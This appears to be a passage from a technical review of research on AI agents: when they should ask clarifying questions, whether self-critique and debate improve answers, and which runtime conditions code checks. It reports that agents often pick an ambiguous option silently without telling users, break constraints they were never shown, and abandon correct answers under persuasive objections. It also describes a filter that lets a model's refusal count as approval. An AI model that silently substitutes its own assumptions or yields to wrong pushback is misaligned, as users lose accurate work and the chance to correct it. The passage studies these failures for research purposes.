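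Five models did every task in a clear version, in an ambiguous version, and in the ambiguous version with a chance to ask a question. Before asking, an agent could look through the data but not train anything. It then wrote one question of up to 50 words, or "NONE". Another model, Claude Haiku 4.6, served as an oracle that had the missing fact and replied truthfully, but only to what the agent had literally asked, so an agent that asked how to split the data learned nothing about the target column.

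The results for the column tasks, with scores from 0 to 1, were:

| Model | Score, clear | Score, ambiguous | Score, ambiguous with a question | Wrong column, ambiguous | Wrong column, ambiguous with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 43% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 47% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 59% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 39% | 4% |
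| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 63% | 24% |

When they asked no question, the agents predicted the wrong column in 39–63% of the ambiguous tasks, roughly the error rate expected from guessing between two equally plausible columns. The problem is that they hardly ever told the user there had been a choice. At most 4% of any model's final answers presented the column as an assumption the user could change. Some models had noticed the ambiguity. Gemini 3 Flash mentioned it in 64% of its reasoning traces, and three quarters of its final answers named the column it had used, but none invited a correction. A scaffold could require every final answer to invite one. The invitation would come only after the work was done, but it would burden the user much less than a question.

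Letting models ask for clarification recovered between 60% and 89% of the lost score, depending on the model. GPT-5.4 benefited less than most. It asked in 94% of the ambiguous tasks but still predicted the wrong column in 24%. Many of its questions must therefore have missed the ambiguity or produced answers it didn't use.

When the description left out the scoring rule, the agents lost less, between 0.04 and 0.09, and asking a question recovered nearly all of that loss. But missing information didn't cause every poor submission. GPT-5.4 Nano submitted something trivial, such as the same prediction for every case, in 49% of these tasks, and in 46% even when it could ask.

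### Permissive and conservative prompts

Those recoveries came with a permissive prompt, which allowed the agent one question. Stoisser and colleagues also tried a conservative prompt, which told the agent to ask only if the description and data could not resolve an ambiguity and warned of a penalty for unnecessary questions. In each cell below, the first figure is how often the agent asked on ambiguous tasks, where it should ask, and the second is how often it asked on clear tasks, where it should not.

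| Model | Column tasks, permissive | Column tasks, conservative | Scoring tasks, permissive | Scoring tasks, conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98% / 88% | 96% / 2% | 95% / 95% | 16% / 5% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 100% / 98% | 51% / 8% | 79% / 87% | 0% / 5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% / 100% | 67% / 2% | 100% / 100% | 5% / 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% / 51% | 94% / 0% | 100% / 33% | 70% / 0% |
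| GPT-5.4 | 94% / 65% | 33% / 4% | 100% / 87% | 0% / 0% |

Although the permissive prompt made questions optional, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked one every time. On the clear column tasks, 88% of its questions were about matters of taste. On the clear scoring tasks, 85% of Gemini 3 Flash's questions were requests for things the oracle wasn't meant to provide, such as modelling advice.

The conservative prompt nearly eliminated unnecessary questions, but it also eliminated many necessary ones. GPT-5.4, which had asked about every ambiguous scoring task, now asked about none and silently picked a default instead. One likely reason is that the prompt told agents not to ask about anything they could work out themselves, and a missing scoring rule looks like something a competent person can fill in. When the agents did the scoring tasks without a chance to ask, no model's trace contained an explicit mention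 of the missing rule.

Stoisser and colleagues conclude that wording alone does not reliably teach agents when to ask. That holds for four of the five models. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close with the conservative prompt. It asked for clarification on 94% of the ambiguous column tasks, 70% of the ambiguous scoring tasks and none of the clear ones. A developer can't tell from the prompt how a given model will behave. Test sets need clear tasks as well as ambiguous ones, because Claude Haiku 4.5, which asks constantly, would get a perfect score on ambiguous tasks alone.

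### Which gaps a question can fill

Asking for clarification helps much more with some kinds of incomplete request than with others. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes six incomplete versions of each of 48 computer tasks. The goal, the context (such as which file or data source to use) or the constraints on what the agent may do were either ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four scaffolds.

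Nobody replied to the agents' questions. To estimate how much a reply would have helped, the researchers replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked for clarification with the average that the same model and scaffold achieved on the complete version of the task. A run counted as a success if the agent finished the work and kept to the constraints. On the complete versions, 76.5% of runs succeeded.

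| What was unclear | Success observed | Success estimated with replies |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, ambiguous | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal, missing | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context, ambiguous | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context, missing | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints, ambiguous | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints, missing | 0.0% | 3.2% |

These estimates generously assume that a single question recovers everything the request left out. They also depend on how often the agents asked, and the gains for constraints are small largely because agents rarely asked about them. Without the constraints, agents finished the task in 77.5% of runs, slightly more than with complete instructions, but they broke a rule in every one of those runs. This shows why questions are a poor safeguard for constraints, although it is harsh to penalize an agent for breaking a rule it never saw. An agent without a goal gets stuck and so has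 a reason to ask, but one that doesn't know about a prohibition can finish the task anyway. If the traveller's employer forbids non-refundable tickets, that rule has to be in the request or in the code that makes the payment.

The estimated gain for a missing goal is more than three times that for an ambiguous one. Pu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared ways of damaging a prompt. Vague wording such as "the file" often led agents to make wrong assumptions confidently, whereas deleting the detail may have made the gap easier to notice.

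Whether an agent asks for clarification also depends on its scaffold, the code around the model. In AM-BENCH, agents in the NullClaw scaffold asked in 26.6% of runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 8.5–10.7% in the other three scaffolds. The difference between the models was smaller, so a developer whose agent never asks has reason to check the scaffold before the model.

### Poor questions

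An agent that notices missing information still has to ask about it well. Pu and colleagues removed details from tasks in three benchmarks and gave agents a tool for questioning a simulated user, a language model that had the original instructions. On the benchmark that tests the use of external tools, the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts rose by 32 percentage points for both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many questions per run.

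The researchers then had a judge model look for faults in the questions. The most common fault was poor wording, especially several questions packed into one. The judge found poor wording in 97% of the runs in which GPT-5.2 asked something, and in 45% of those in which Gemini 3 Flash did. Depending on the model, 35% to 47% of runs contained a badly aimed question. A model assigned these labels, so the exact percentages may be off, but developers can look for these faults in a log.

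Agents ask fewer questions when they believe that questions burden the user. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one condition that the user was waiting to help, and in another that the user was a busy executive who should be interrupted only to prevent a factual error. Over 300 runs, it asked the waiting user 266 questions, which raised its average progress through the tasks by 25.6 points. It asked the executive 124 questions, for a gain of 16.7 points. The extra 142 questions added only 8.9 points, about half the gain per question of the first 124. A developer who can describe the user's situation honestly in the prompt can easily adjust the number of questions this way, though not their quality.

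*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 web browser tasks. A language model played users with different backgrounds, such as a retired person on a modest income or a manager with a deadline, and reworded each task as that user would. Average task completion fell from 68.9% with the original instructions to 44.1% with the reworded ones. The tested models could ask up to five questions per task, but they asked only 609 in 3,330 runs, and only 24% of the questions concerned a requirement the user had left out.

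### Forcing the agent to ask

The *Ambig-DS* results support requiring the agent to ask a question before it starts work. With the conservative prompt, GPT-5.4 never asked about a missing scoring rule. Code that blocks work until the agent sends a question would have made GPT-5.4 send something, but could not have ensured that the question was useful.

Li and colleagues required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before it acted. This did not improve completion of requests in users' own words, which went from 43.4% to 42.1%. On tasks that involved taking an action, such as sending an email, and already included the complete original instructions, completion fell from 58.3% to 47.2%. The simulated user had answered the unnecessary question by making up extra constraints. The drop amounts to only four of 36 tasks, and the scoring still followed the original instructions, so an agent could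 lose points for obeying the user's new constraints.

Asking helped much more in *Ambig-DS* than in the browser tasks because every ambiguous task in *Ambig-DS* had one decisive gap, created deliberately, and an oracle that could fill it. Li and colleagues examined the 1,230 browser runs that scored lower than the same model had with the original instructions. In 59.9% of them, the agent acted on the user's request but got something wrong. In another 11.2%, the user had asked the agent to stop at a draft or wait for approval, and the scoring counted the stop as a failure. Only 17.1% lost points purely on requirements the user had never mentioned, so even perfect questions about omissions would have directly addressed only those runs.

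A mandatory question therefore makes most sense for tasks in which the same decisive detail is often missing, and the protocol can then name that detail. For the flight-booking agent, the rule should be that the traveller must confirm the airport whenever a city name matches more than one, rather than just that the agent must ask something. Ordinary code can detect the match and supply the wording of the question. The experiments here did not test such a rule, and it covers only the ambiguities the developer anticipated.

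### Training the choice of question

For gaps that nobody has listed in advance, the obvious reply to the results on poor questions is to train a model to ask better ones. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *CLARITI*, did this for bug reports. A small model reads a report from which the researchers have removed some details and writes its questions. GPT-5 plays the user and answers from the full report, and a separate agent then tries to fix the bug. The results on 250 reports were:

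| Who asked | Bugs fixed | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but with the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI's real improvement over GPT-5 is that it needed 41% fewer questions. Its lead of three bugs could easily be chance. Its training rewarded questions that were specific to the report, not already answered in it, answerable by the user, and about the kinds of detail most useful for a repair. To find out which kinds those were, the researchers ran the agent on 700 reports with different parts missing. Error messages seemed to matter most, although the estimates were too uncertain for a firm ranking. CLARITI devoted 26.4% of its questions to error messages, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5.

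The requirement that the user be able to answer the question is easy to overlook. Someone who reports a bug can copy out an error message but usually doesn't know in what order the program's internal components run. When the researchers removed the reward for answerable questions from the training, the agent fixed only 24.4% of the bugs, hardly more than with no questions at all. They conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent by cluttering its context. That may be part of the reason, but the share of answerable questions had only fallen from 37.3% to 34.1%. GPT-5 Nano's share was 33.9%, and with its questions the agent still fixed 29.6% of the bugs, so the retrained model's questions must also have been worse in some other way. Even the best questioner asked mostly questions that the user could not usefully answer.

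CLARITI mainly learned what to ask, while CLEAT, Huang and colleagues' method based on residual query value, also learns whether to ask. During training, the agent continues a task several times from the same point, in some runs after asking a particular question and in others without asking it. The difference between the average results directly measures the question's value. A small additional model, the controller, learns to predict this value. In use, it picks the question with the highest predicted value and asks it only if that value is above zero. The agent trains on the same runs because questions become more valuable as it gets better at using answers, and the controller's predictions must reflect that change.

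With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten settings tested. On a travel-planning test, it scored 13.2 percentage points higher than the next best method. The trained agent did better than the original even with the controller switched off. One drawback is that training requires returning repeatedly to the same moment with the same hidden wishes, which is possible with a simulator but not with a real customer.

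The same comparison includes two earlier methods, CLAM and INTENT-SIM, which ask a clarifying question when an estimate of ambiguity or uncertainty passes a threshold. CLAM raised the travel-planning score from 26.7% to 46.2%, but lowered the score on another task from the same collection from 49.1% to 20.3%. INTENT-SIM made almost no difference to travel planning and raised the score on an airline's customer-service tasks from 23.8% to 33.3%. A threshold test of this kind measures how unclear a request is (*p* in the decision rule), but not how much the answer would change the result, which varies by type of task.

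### Simulated users and real ones

All these results come from simulated users or, in AM-BENCH, from no user at all. The oracle in *Ambig-DS* always gives a correct answer, whereas a real colleague may be unavailable, misremember which column is which, or not have decided yet. Stoisser and colleagues therefore treat their recovery figures as an upper bound, although they note that a real conversation would allow more than one question. The simulated user in CLARITI has all the information in the full bug report and no more, while a real user might have less, or could go and find out.

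Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which Zhou and colleagues replaced the simulated customers in a customer-service benchmark with 451 people. The simulated customers were wordier and more polite than the people, and gave more complete information at the start. Real requests therefore probably have more gaps to ask about, especially as people may reveal what they want piecemeal over a conversation. But people who leave things out of a request may well leave things out of an answer too, so it is hard to say whether simulations overstate or understate the benefit of asking. Simulated users' satisfaction scores are no more reliable. When two people rated 990 of the results in PersonaCUABench, each gave the same score out of five as the simulated user only about 37% of the time.

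The least certain term in the decision rule is *c*, the cost of an interruption. Pu and colleagues counted questions and described busier or more patient users to the agent, but left measuring this cost to future work. Simulated users don't lose time or get annoyed and give up. The developer of the flight-booking agent can measure the cost with real travellers by adding the question about Portland to a random half of the ambiguous requests, then comparing how many people abandon the booking with how many later have to change their ticket.

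## Requiring the model to argue against its own answer

Even after the traveller has confirmed which Portland they mean, the flight-booking agent might pick a cheap fare with a 35-minute connection and overlook the risk of missing it. A counter-argument step makes the model look for such faults by arguing against its draft before it commits. However, the model can also find objections to a good answer and then abandon it.

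### Forms of the step

The form that takes the least compute is a critique in the same pass. In response to a single prompt, the model answers, argues against that answer, and then gives its final choice. This adds little text, but the model writes its objections right after arguing for its draft answer, which probably biases them.

When the critique runs in a separate context, the scaffold sends the question and the draft in a new call to the same model or a different one. In that call, the draft appears as someone else's work. Herd's preferred reviewer, a fresh copy of the model that has seen less of the conversation, works this way.

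A stricter form adds a ruling. The critic must oppose the draft whether or not it looks right, and the model has to judge the opposing case before it may answer again. For the flight-booking agent, the last stage might look like this:

```
Case against your choice: [inserted by the scaffold]
Is the flight it recommends the right one? [YES/NO] because [...]
Final choice: [flight]
```

### From early self-correction to reasoning models

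Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested a simple version of this on four models. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again using the review, with no outside feedback on whether the answer was right. After two rounds, every model scored lower on every benchmark it took. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on the GSM8K word problems, and Llama 2 from 62.0% to 36.5%. GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 41.8% on multiple-choice commonsense questions, where the wrong options tend to look plausible.

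Huang and colleagues traced the gains reported in earlier studies to the way those studies were set up. Some used the known answer to decide when to stop revising, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. With that help, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K. In another study, the request for a revision spelled out requirements that the original prompt had left vague. When Huang and colleagues moved those requirements into the original prompt, the first draft scored 81.8% on a constrained writing task, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%. If a developer knows what the critic will look for, it is therefore better to ask for it in the original prompt.

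Reasoning models already reconsider their work as they go, so an added critique might affect them differently. In *Double-Checker* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), two open reasoning models critiqued their own solutions to AIME 2024 problems. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 57.1% to 58.7% and the larger's from 72.1% to 72.9%, so the critique step no longer did harm but helped little. The smaller model never wrote an informative critique, and the larger did so in only 8.5% of cases.

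Xu and colleagues then trained the models on 1,730 examples, a mixture of ordinary solutions and critiques with revisions. The model that wrote the training critiques was told whether each answer was right. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model critiqued its solution up to three times, stopping when it judged the answer correct. Its average over five benchmarks rose from 51.1% to 61.9%, compared with 53.9% for a copy trained on the same questions without critiques. More than two fifths of the gain came from GPQA's hard science questions. The original model had scored 20.7% on them, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the training may have fixed something other than its reasoning. On the four mathematics benchmarks, the average rose from 58.7% to 66.3%.

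### A probe for holding and yielding

A final score shows only the net effect of a critique, which can spoil right answers as well as repair wrong ones. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) counted the spoiled and repaired answers separately in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, a Microsoft Research study. They gave two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B, 327 questions from tests of mathematics, science, code and common sense. Each model answered every question once, and then 17 challengers wrote a case against each answer. The challengers ranged from a 4-billion-parameter model to frontier systems and included the tested model itself.

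The challengers had to dispute the answer's strategy and reasoning even where these looked correct, and each finished by giving its own answer. The tested model read the challenge, judged it, and gave a final answer. Because the researchers had graded both the first answer and the challenger's, they knew whether the model should keep its first answer or accept the challenger's.

| Who was right before the final answer | Qwen3-8B: share of cases | Qwen3-8B: ended right | Gemma-2 9B: share of cases | Gemma-2 9B: ended right |
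|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model only | 39.9% | 53.3% | 24.3% | 25.1% |
| Challenger only | 16.4% | 84.1% | 30.0% | 93.2% |
| Both | 28.3% | 98.7% | 15.8% | 94.8% |
| Neither | 15.4% | 3.5% | 29.9% | 10.1% |

Gemma-2 9B accepted nearly every correct objection (second row), but it also gave up three quarters of its right answers when the objection was wrong (first row). It mostly adopted whatever the challenger proposed. Abbasloo and Cheng had three frontier models review 121 cases in which a base model had given up a right answer, without telling them which answer was right. The three classified all 121 as cases where the model had either conceded without any valid pushback or merely restated the challenge.

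### When the step breaks even

Let *H* be the number of cases in which only the model is right, and *h* the rate at which it then holds. Let *Y* be the number in which only the challenger is right, and *y* the rate at which the model then ends up right. Leaving aside the cases where both or neither are right, the step raises accuracy when

*Y* × *y* > *H* × (1 − *h*)

Per 100 cases, Qwen3-8B repaired 13.8 wrong answers (16.4 × 0.841) and lost 18.6 right ones (39.9 × 0.467). With the other two rows of the table included, its accuracy fell from 68.2% to 63.5%. Gemma-2 9B lost about as many right answers, 18.2, but repaired 28.0 wrong ones, and its accuracy rose from 40.1% to 52.1%. Gemma-2 9B gained more despite its worse judgement because it had more mistakes to repair.

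Much of Gemma's gain came from stronger models. When the challenger was GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model, Gemma's final answers were right 76.3% of the time. That is only 0.2 percentage points more than if it had copied the challenger's answer on every question, so a developer with access to such a model might as well use it for the task directly.

The inequality can also be written as a threshold. Among the cases in which exactly one side is right, the challenger has to be that side in a share of at least

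*q* = (1 − *h*) / (1 − *h* + *y*)

This comes to 36% for Qwen3-8B and 45% for Gemma-2 9B. The actual shares in the probe were 29% for Qwen, below its threshold, and 55% for Gemma, above its threshold.

These rates are for small models, averaged over 17 challengers. Qwen3-8B's final accuracy ranged from 50.6% against Gemini 3.8 Flash to 77.1% against GPT-5.6-sol. Gemini was instructed to disagree, and in a related test on nine benchmarks, the answers it proposed against Qwen's were right only 36.2% of the time. A strong model that has to object can evidently make a persuasive case for a wrong answer. The frontier models in the probe only wrote challenges, so the results do not measure how often they would give up right answers of their own.

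The calculation also gives equal weight to losing a correct answer and fixing a wrong one, and it leaves out the price of the extra calls. A developer can measure *h* and *y* by running the step on a few hundred tasks with known answers and counting how many answers change from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

### The model as its own critic

The average over challengers is a poor guide for a protocol in which one model writes both the answer and the critique. When Abbasloo and Cheng had models critique their own answers in a separate context, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 68.2% to 60.5%, and Gemma-2 9B's from 40.0% to 30.9%. A critic with the same knowledge as the author presumably has few correct answers to offer that the author missed, but it can still write a convincing objection. In a run with three rounds of self-critique, Gemma's accuracy fell from 32.0% after the first round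 to 23.9% after the second and 21.0% after the third.

More computation did not solve the problem. On nine public benchmarks, Qwen3-8B's first answers were right 53.3% of the time, and its answers after self-critique 50.0%. A further review brought the figure to 50.1%, and on the probe such a review left 95% of answers unchanged. Sampling 64 final answers and taking the most common one gave 52.2%, still below the score for first answers. Voting evens out random variation, but a model that tends to side with the challenger does so in most of its samples. When every sample faced the same challenge from Gemini 3.8 Flash, voting lowered the rate at which Qwen kept its right answers from 30.6% to 21.6%.

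Firmer instructions helped slightly. The strongest one Abbasloo and Cheng tried told the model to change its answer only if the objection proved it wrong beyond doubt. With it, Qwen held to its answer 59.5% of the time, up from 53.4%, and Gemma 30.9%, up from 24.8%, but both yielded to correct objections a little less often. Training Qwen to answer more accurately didn't help. The accuracy of its first answers rose from 67.6% to 71.4% during training, but the share of right answers it gave up under challenge also rose, from 31.8% to 38.9%.

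Some slightly larger models rarely give up a right answer when faced with their own critique. Before any special training, Qwen3-14B did so on 1.8% of all questions, compared with about 10% for Qwen3-8B. Gemma 3 12B did so on 20.2%, so size is not the whole explanation, and the rate has to be measured for each model.

### Training on objections and rulings

What did help was training on the disagreement itself, a method Abbasloo and Cheng call Self-Disagreement. The model writes an answer (the thesis). In a separate context, it writes a case against that answer (the antithesis) without access to the correct solution. It then rules on whether the case's answer is correct, and gives its final answer (the synthesis). Leaving out the penalties for bad formatting, the reward is

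*R* = *βS* + *T* + 0.4*V* − 0.5*C* − 0.5*U*

Each capital letter on the right is 1 if the event it stands for happened and 0 otherwise. *S* means the final answer was right, *T* means the first answer was right, and *V* means the ruling was right. *C* means the model gave up a right answer, and *U* means it rejected a correct objection and kept its wrong answer. The factor *β* is 2 when both the first answer and the objection's answer were wrong, because the model then has to find the solution on its own, and 1 otherwise. The antithesis receives no reward, so the formula does not encourage objections that are easy to dismiss.

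The researchers trained on 476 questions that the original model got right between 5% and 60% of the time. They then ran the probe again:

| | Held when right | Ended right when the challenger was | Final accuracy | Break-even share *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 53.3% | 84.1% | 63.5% | 36% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 88.9% | 53.3% | 75.8% | 17% |
| Gemma-2 9B, original | 25.1% | 93.2% | 52.1% | 45% |
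| Gemma-2 9B, trained | 89.5% | 55.4% | 67.4% | 16% |

The trained models reject many more correct objections than before, so training might only have made them less likely to change any answer, right or wrong. To test this, Abbasloo and Cheng gave the original and trained models the same first answers and the same objections, and biased the original towards its first answer until it switched as rarely as the trained one. The original's final accuracy was still 4.4 to 12.4 points lower, depending on the model and the challenger, so the trained models were better at choosing which answers to keep.

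The content of the objections mattered too. Qwen3-8B gained 5.9 points on the nine benchmarks with the full method, but only 2.7 when a fixed passage of vague complaints replaced the real objection. It gained 5.1 with the larger Qwen3-14B as the opponent, so a stronger critic was unnecessary. Training the model to review its own answer with no opposing case did not improve its judgement when it was challenged.

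Self-critique is still not worth running after training. On the probe, the trained Qwen3-8B was right 73.0% of the time before its own critique and 73.4% after it, while the trained Gemma-2 9B went from 58.5% to 57.7%. The training stops the critique step from doing harm and protects the model when a user or another agent disputes its answer. All the rewards came from questions with known answers that a program can match, so it is unclear whether the method would work for a judgement such as how tight a connection is acceptable.

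### Critique as a signal of doubt

*iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2026) reports the most encouraging result for a prompted self-critique. Its prompt asks the model to explain its answer, explicitly requires it to argue against that answer, and then asks for its choice with confidence scores for both sides. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was more accurate with this prompt than with an ordinary step-by-step prompt on all six benchmarks. The largest gain was on GSM8K, from 77.6% to 84.8%, and the smallest was 0.9 points.

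However, the figures with self-critique are identical to those for the researchers' complete system, which does more than prompt the model. A small classifier examines 41 features of the response, such as hedging words, contrasts and stated confidence. If these suggest a correctable error, the system starts a debate in which two copies of the model argue and a third judges.

In the paper's breakdown for GSM8K, ordinary step-by-step answers were right 71.3% of the time. Debates started by the classifier corrected another 16.2% of the answers and made 2.7% wrong, which accounts for the full rise to 84.8%. The same calculation works for the other five benchmarks, to within rounding. So the self-critique seems to have helped by showing which questions needed a debate, rather than by correcting answers itself.

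This result is still useful because it changes the break-even calculation. When Fan and colleagues ran a debate on every GSM8K question, it corrected 19.1% of answers and turned 14.0% from right to wrong. The classifier kept most of the corrections and avoided most of the new errors, using under a third of the tokens. It was trained on two other datasets, so it didn't need labelled examples of the task.

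The gain may not be as large in other settings, because the starting score of 71.3% left unusually large room for improvement. GPT-4 had scored 95.5% on GSM8K in 2023. With GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, the complete system raised the score from 70.4% to 76.5%. The flight-booking agent could do the equivalent by writing an objection to every choice but calling a second reviewer only when the objection and the defence look about equally strong.

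### A separate monitor

*Knowing When to Critique* (Hou, Chang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a critique works better when a separate monitor writes it. Their system, MetaCrit, makes four calls to the same model. The first writes an answer. The second, the monitor, questions whether that answer is valid and complete, but may not rewrite it or supply a solution. The third criticizes the reasoning using the monitor's comments, and the fourth reconciles all three texts into a final answer.

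With GPT-3.5-Turbo, MetaCrit scored 94.1% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, while step-by-step prompting scored 70.4%. MetaCrit's score fell to 75.3% without the monitor and to 76.6% without the third call. Hou and colleagues also added the sentence "Distinguish trick questions if needed" to the prompts of eight other methods, and all eight got worse on TruthfulQA. Step-by-step prompting fell to 60.2%, and Self-Refine, which already had the model critique and revise its answer, fell from 75.9% to 18.2%.

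Hou and colleagues conclude that the placement of the critique matters, not its wording, but their comparison changes both. The added sentence contains no request for a critique and implies that the question may be a trick, whereas MetaCrit uses a detailed prompt for each of its four calls. A cleaner comparison added only the monitor to step-by-step prompting, which raised the score from 70.4% to 77.6%, although this also added a second call.

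Abbasloo and Cheng also put the critic in a separate context, and their models still lost accuracy, so separation alone is not enough. Their critic had to object and propose its own answer, while MetaCrit's monitor could find an answer adequate and offered no alternative that the model could adopt. This difference may explain the opposite results, but the experiments also used different models and questions. A developer who wants a critic can at least allow it to report that it found no fault.

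Hou and colleagues also ran MetaCrit on a much stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and its TruthfulQA score rose from 94.3% to 98.8%. Multi-Expert Prompting, which combines answers written from several expert viewpoints, lowered the same model's score to 85.2%. Whether critique helps a frontier model can therefore depend on the protocol. However, TruthfulQA has been public for years, and the researchers suspect that newer models have seen such benchmarks in training. The benchmark also rewards scepticism. On tests of ordinary factual knowledge with GPT-3.5-Turbo, MetaCrit's lead over the closest alternative was within sampling error.

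### Debate compared with voting

If one model is a poor critic of itself, several copies might do better by debating. Such a debate produces many answers, however, and simply counting them also improves accuracy. Suppose three copies are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another. At least two of them are right with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 ≈ 0.78

so a majority vote gains about eight points without any discussion.

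*Debate or Vote* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to think that voting accounts for most of the benefit of debate. In its model, each agent updates its degree of belief in the right answer by Bayes' rule after seeing the other agents' answers. The paper proves that, under a condition on these updates, the belief is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present one. Debate may move an agent toward the right answer or away from it, but on average the agent's belief in that answer stays the same, so the improvement comes from the final vote. *Debate or Vote* also reports experiments in which beliefs behaved roughly this way, and it analyses the case where the condition fails. An agent that could reliably tell good arguments from bad ones would presumably break the condition, because its belief in the right answer would tend to rise.

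Huang and colleagues had found a similar pattern in practice. Three copies of GPT-3.5 debated GSM8K problems for two rounds, producing nine responses per problem, and scored 83.0%. A majority vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2%, and a vote over only three scored 82.5%.

Fan and colleagues, however, found that debate beat a vote over five samples on all six of their benchmarks. On medical exam questions, debate scored 81.9% and the vote scored 77.3%, with roughly similar numbers of tokens. In their debates, one agent defends the answer, another looks for faults, and a judge picks the winner instead of counting votes. The theorem concerns agents that update on one another's answers, so it does not rule out a gain from a judge with some ability to weigh arguments. But the judge is another copy of the same model, and it needs the skill that Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B lacked in the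 probe. It therefore makes sense to try the vote first and keep the debate only if it does better with the same amount of computation.

Voting requires answers that can match. If the flight-booking agent runs nine times, a few lines of code can count how often each flight number comes up. Nine travel plans written as prose will all differ in wording, so someone or something must first judge which of them amount to the same plan.

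## Deciding what must hold at every step

A runtime check tests only a condition that someone has stated in advance, whereas a critic may object to anything in a draft. The chosen conditions therefore determine which errors the runtime checks can catch.

### Five kinds of condition

| Kind | What it requires | Example for the flight-booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Form | The output has the required fields in the right format | Every listed flight has a price, a departure time and a baggage allowance |
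| State | The record keeps everything already in it | The airport that the traveller confirmed stays on record until the booking is complete |
| Precondition | An action has everything it needs before it starts | The agent sends no booking request without a passenger name |
| Logic | A step follows from its premises | If a connection needs 60 minutes and the first flight lands at 14:10, the second leaves no earlier than 15:10 |
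| Meaning | The work matches what the user wants | The plan covers everything the traveller asked for |

Conditions on form usually belong in the contract for a single step, while conditions on state are normally invariants. Short tests in Python can express every kind except meaning. Between two sets, `<=` means that everything in the first is also in the second:

```
form          {"price", "departure", "baggage"} <= set(flight)
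state         set(record_before) <= set(record_after)
precondition  set(required_arguments) <= set(arguments)
logic         onward_departure - arrival >= minimum_connection
```

The logic test works because its premises are numbers. A program can't use subtraction to check the inference that a traveller who hates early mornings will prefer the 11:00 flight. The state test compares only the names of the recorded items, so it would miss a change from Portland, Oregon, to Portland, Maine.

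### Why meaning resists exact statement

To check that a plan covers a request, a program has to compare the plan with a sentence in ordinary language. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for code to remove duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the code could keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or drop every repeated number and return 1, 3, 4. A developer can specify either reading exactly, but the request does not settle which one the user meant. Lahiri concludes that only the user can say whether a specification is right.

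Conditions are also harder to write for agents, because the developer has to write them before seeing the request. A program could check that every item the traveller asked for has a matching task, but it would first need a list of those items. Making that list means interpreting the request, which the agent may have done wrong. If the same model writes both the list and the plan, it can easily leave the same item out of both, and the check will still pass.

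Developers can reduce this problem but not eliminate it. If the traveller enters the date in a form, code can compare it with the date on the ticket. Users also find it easier to judge an example than a formal condition. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri describes, looks for inputs on which several candidate programs give different results, then has the user judge whether a particular result is right. In a small study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly about twice as often with TiCoder as without it. Developers usually have a second model check whatever remains.

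### What developers check in practice

In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the conditions agents need with those their code enforces. They examined 496 places in 40 popular open-source agents where the program calls a model and acts on the reply. For each place, one AI agent listed the necessary conditions from a description of the job, without access to the code. Another listed the conditions in the code, without access to the first list. Human reviewers checked the results, in full or by sample.

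At 82% of these places, code ran checks both before and after the call. Only 5.3% met all the required conditions, and the median place met a third of them. The programs often checked that a reply had the right format but not that its content was acceptable. STORM, an agent that writes research articles, asks a model whether a topic is appropriate and tells it to answer exactly "Yes." or "No." Its code blocks the topic only if the reply begins with "No", so a lowercase "no" or a refusal to answer counts as approval. One line of code could test whether the reply is one of the two permitted words, so the difficulty of stating meaning doesn't explain this failure.

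Many conditions appeared only in the prompt, and no code tested whether the model met them. This was true of 67% of the conditions on how a program asks the model for something. Across all the agents, it was true of 268 conditions that concerned only form, which code can always test. For example, TradingAgents asks its model for at most eight market indicators with exact names, but its code tests only whether the reply contains a tool call.

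The firmest way to enforce a condition is to make violating it impossible. For example, the scaffold can give the agent no way to book a non-refundable ticket. Weng and colleagues found limits of this kind in only 25% of the cases where they judged that an agent needed one.

The 5.3% depends on which conditions count as necessary, and the researchers accept that other analysts might choose slightly different ones. But they counted a condition only if a specific failure could occur without it, it rejected no legitimate result, and the other conditions did not already imply it. A developer can apply the same criteria before adding a condition to an agent.

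### Forethought's contracts and invariants

*Forethought* (Bhat, Anaya Gonzalez et al., 2026) describes a system in which every step has a contract. The system turns a request into tool calls in five stages, using ordinary code and five small models, each trained for one narrow job. A larger base model then reads the resulting trace and writes the final response.

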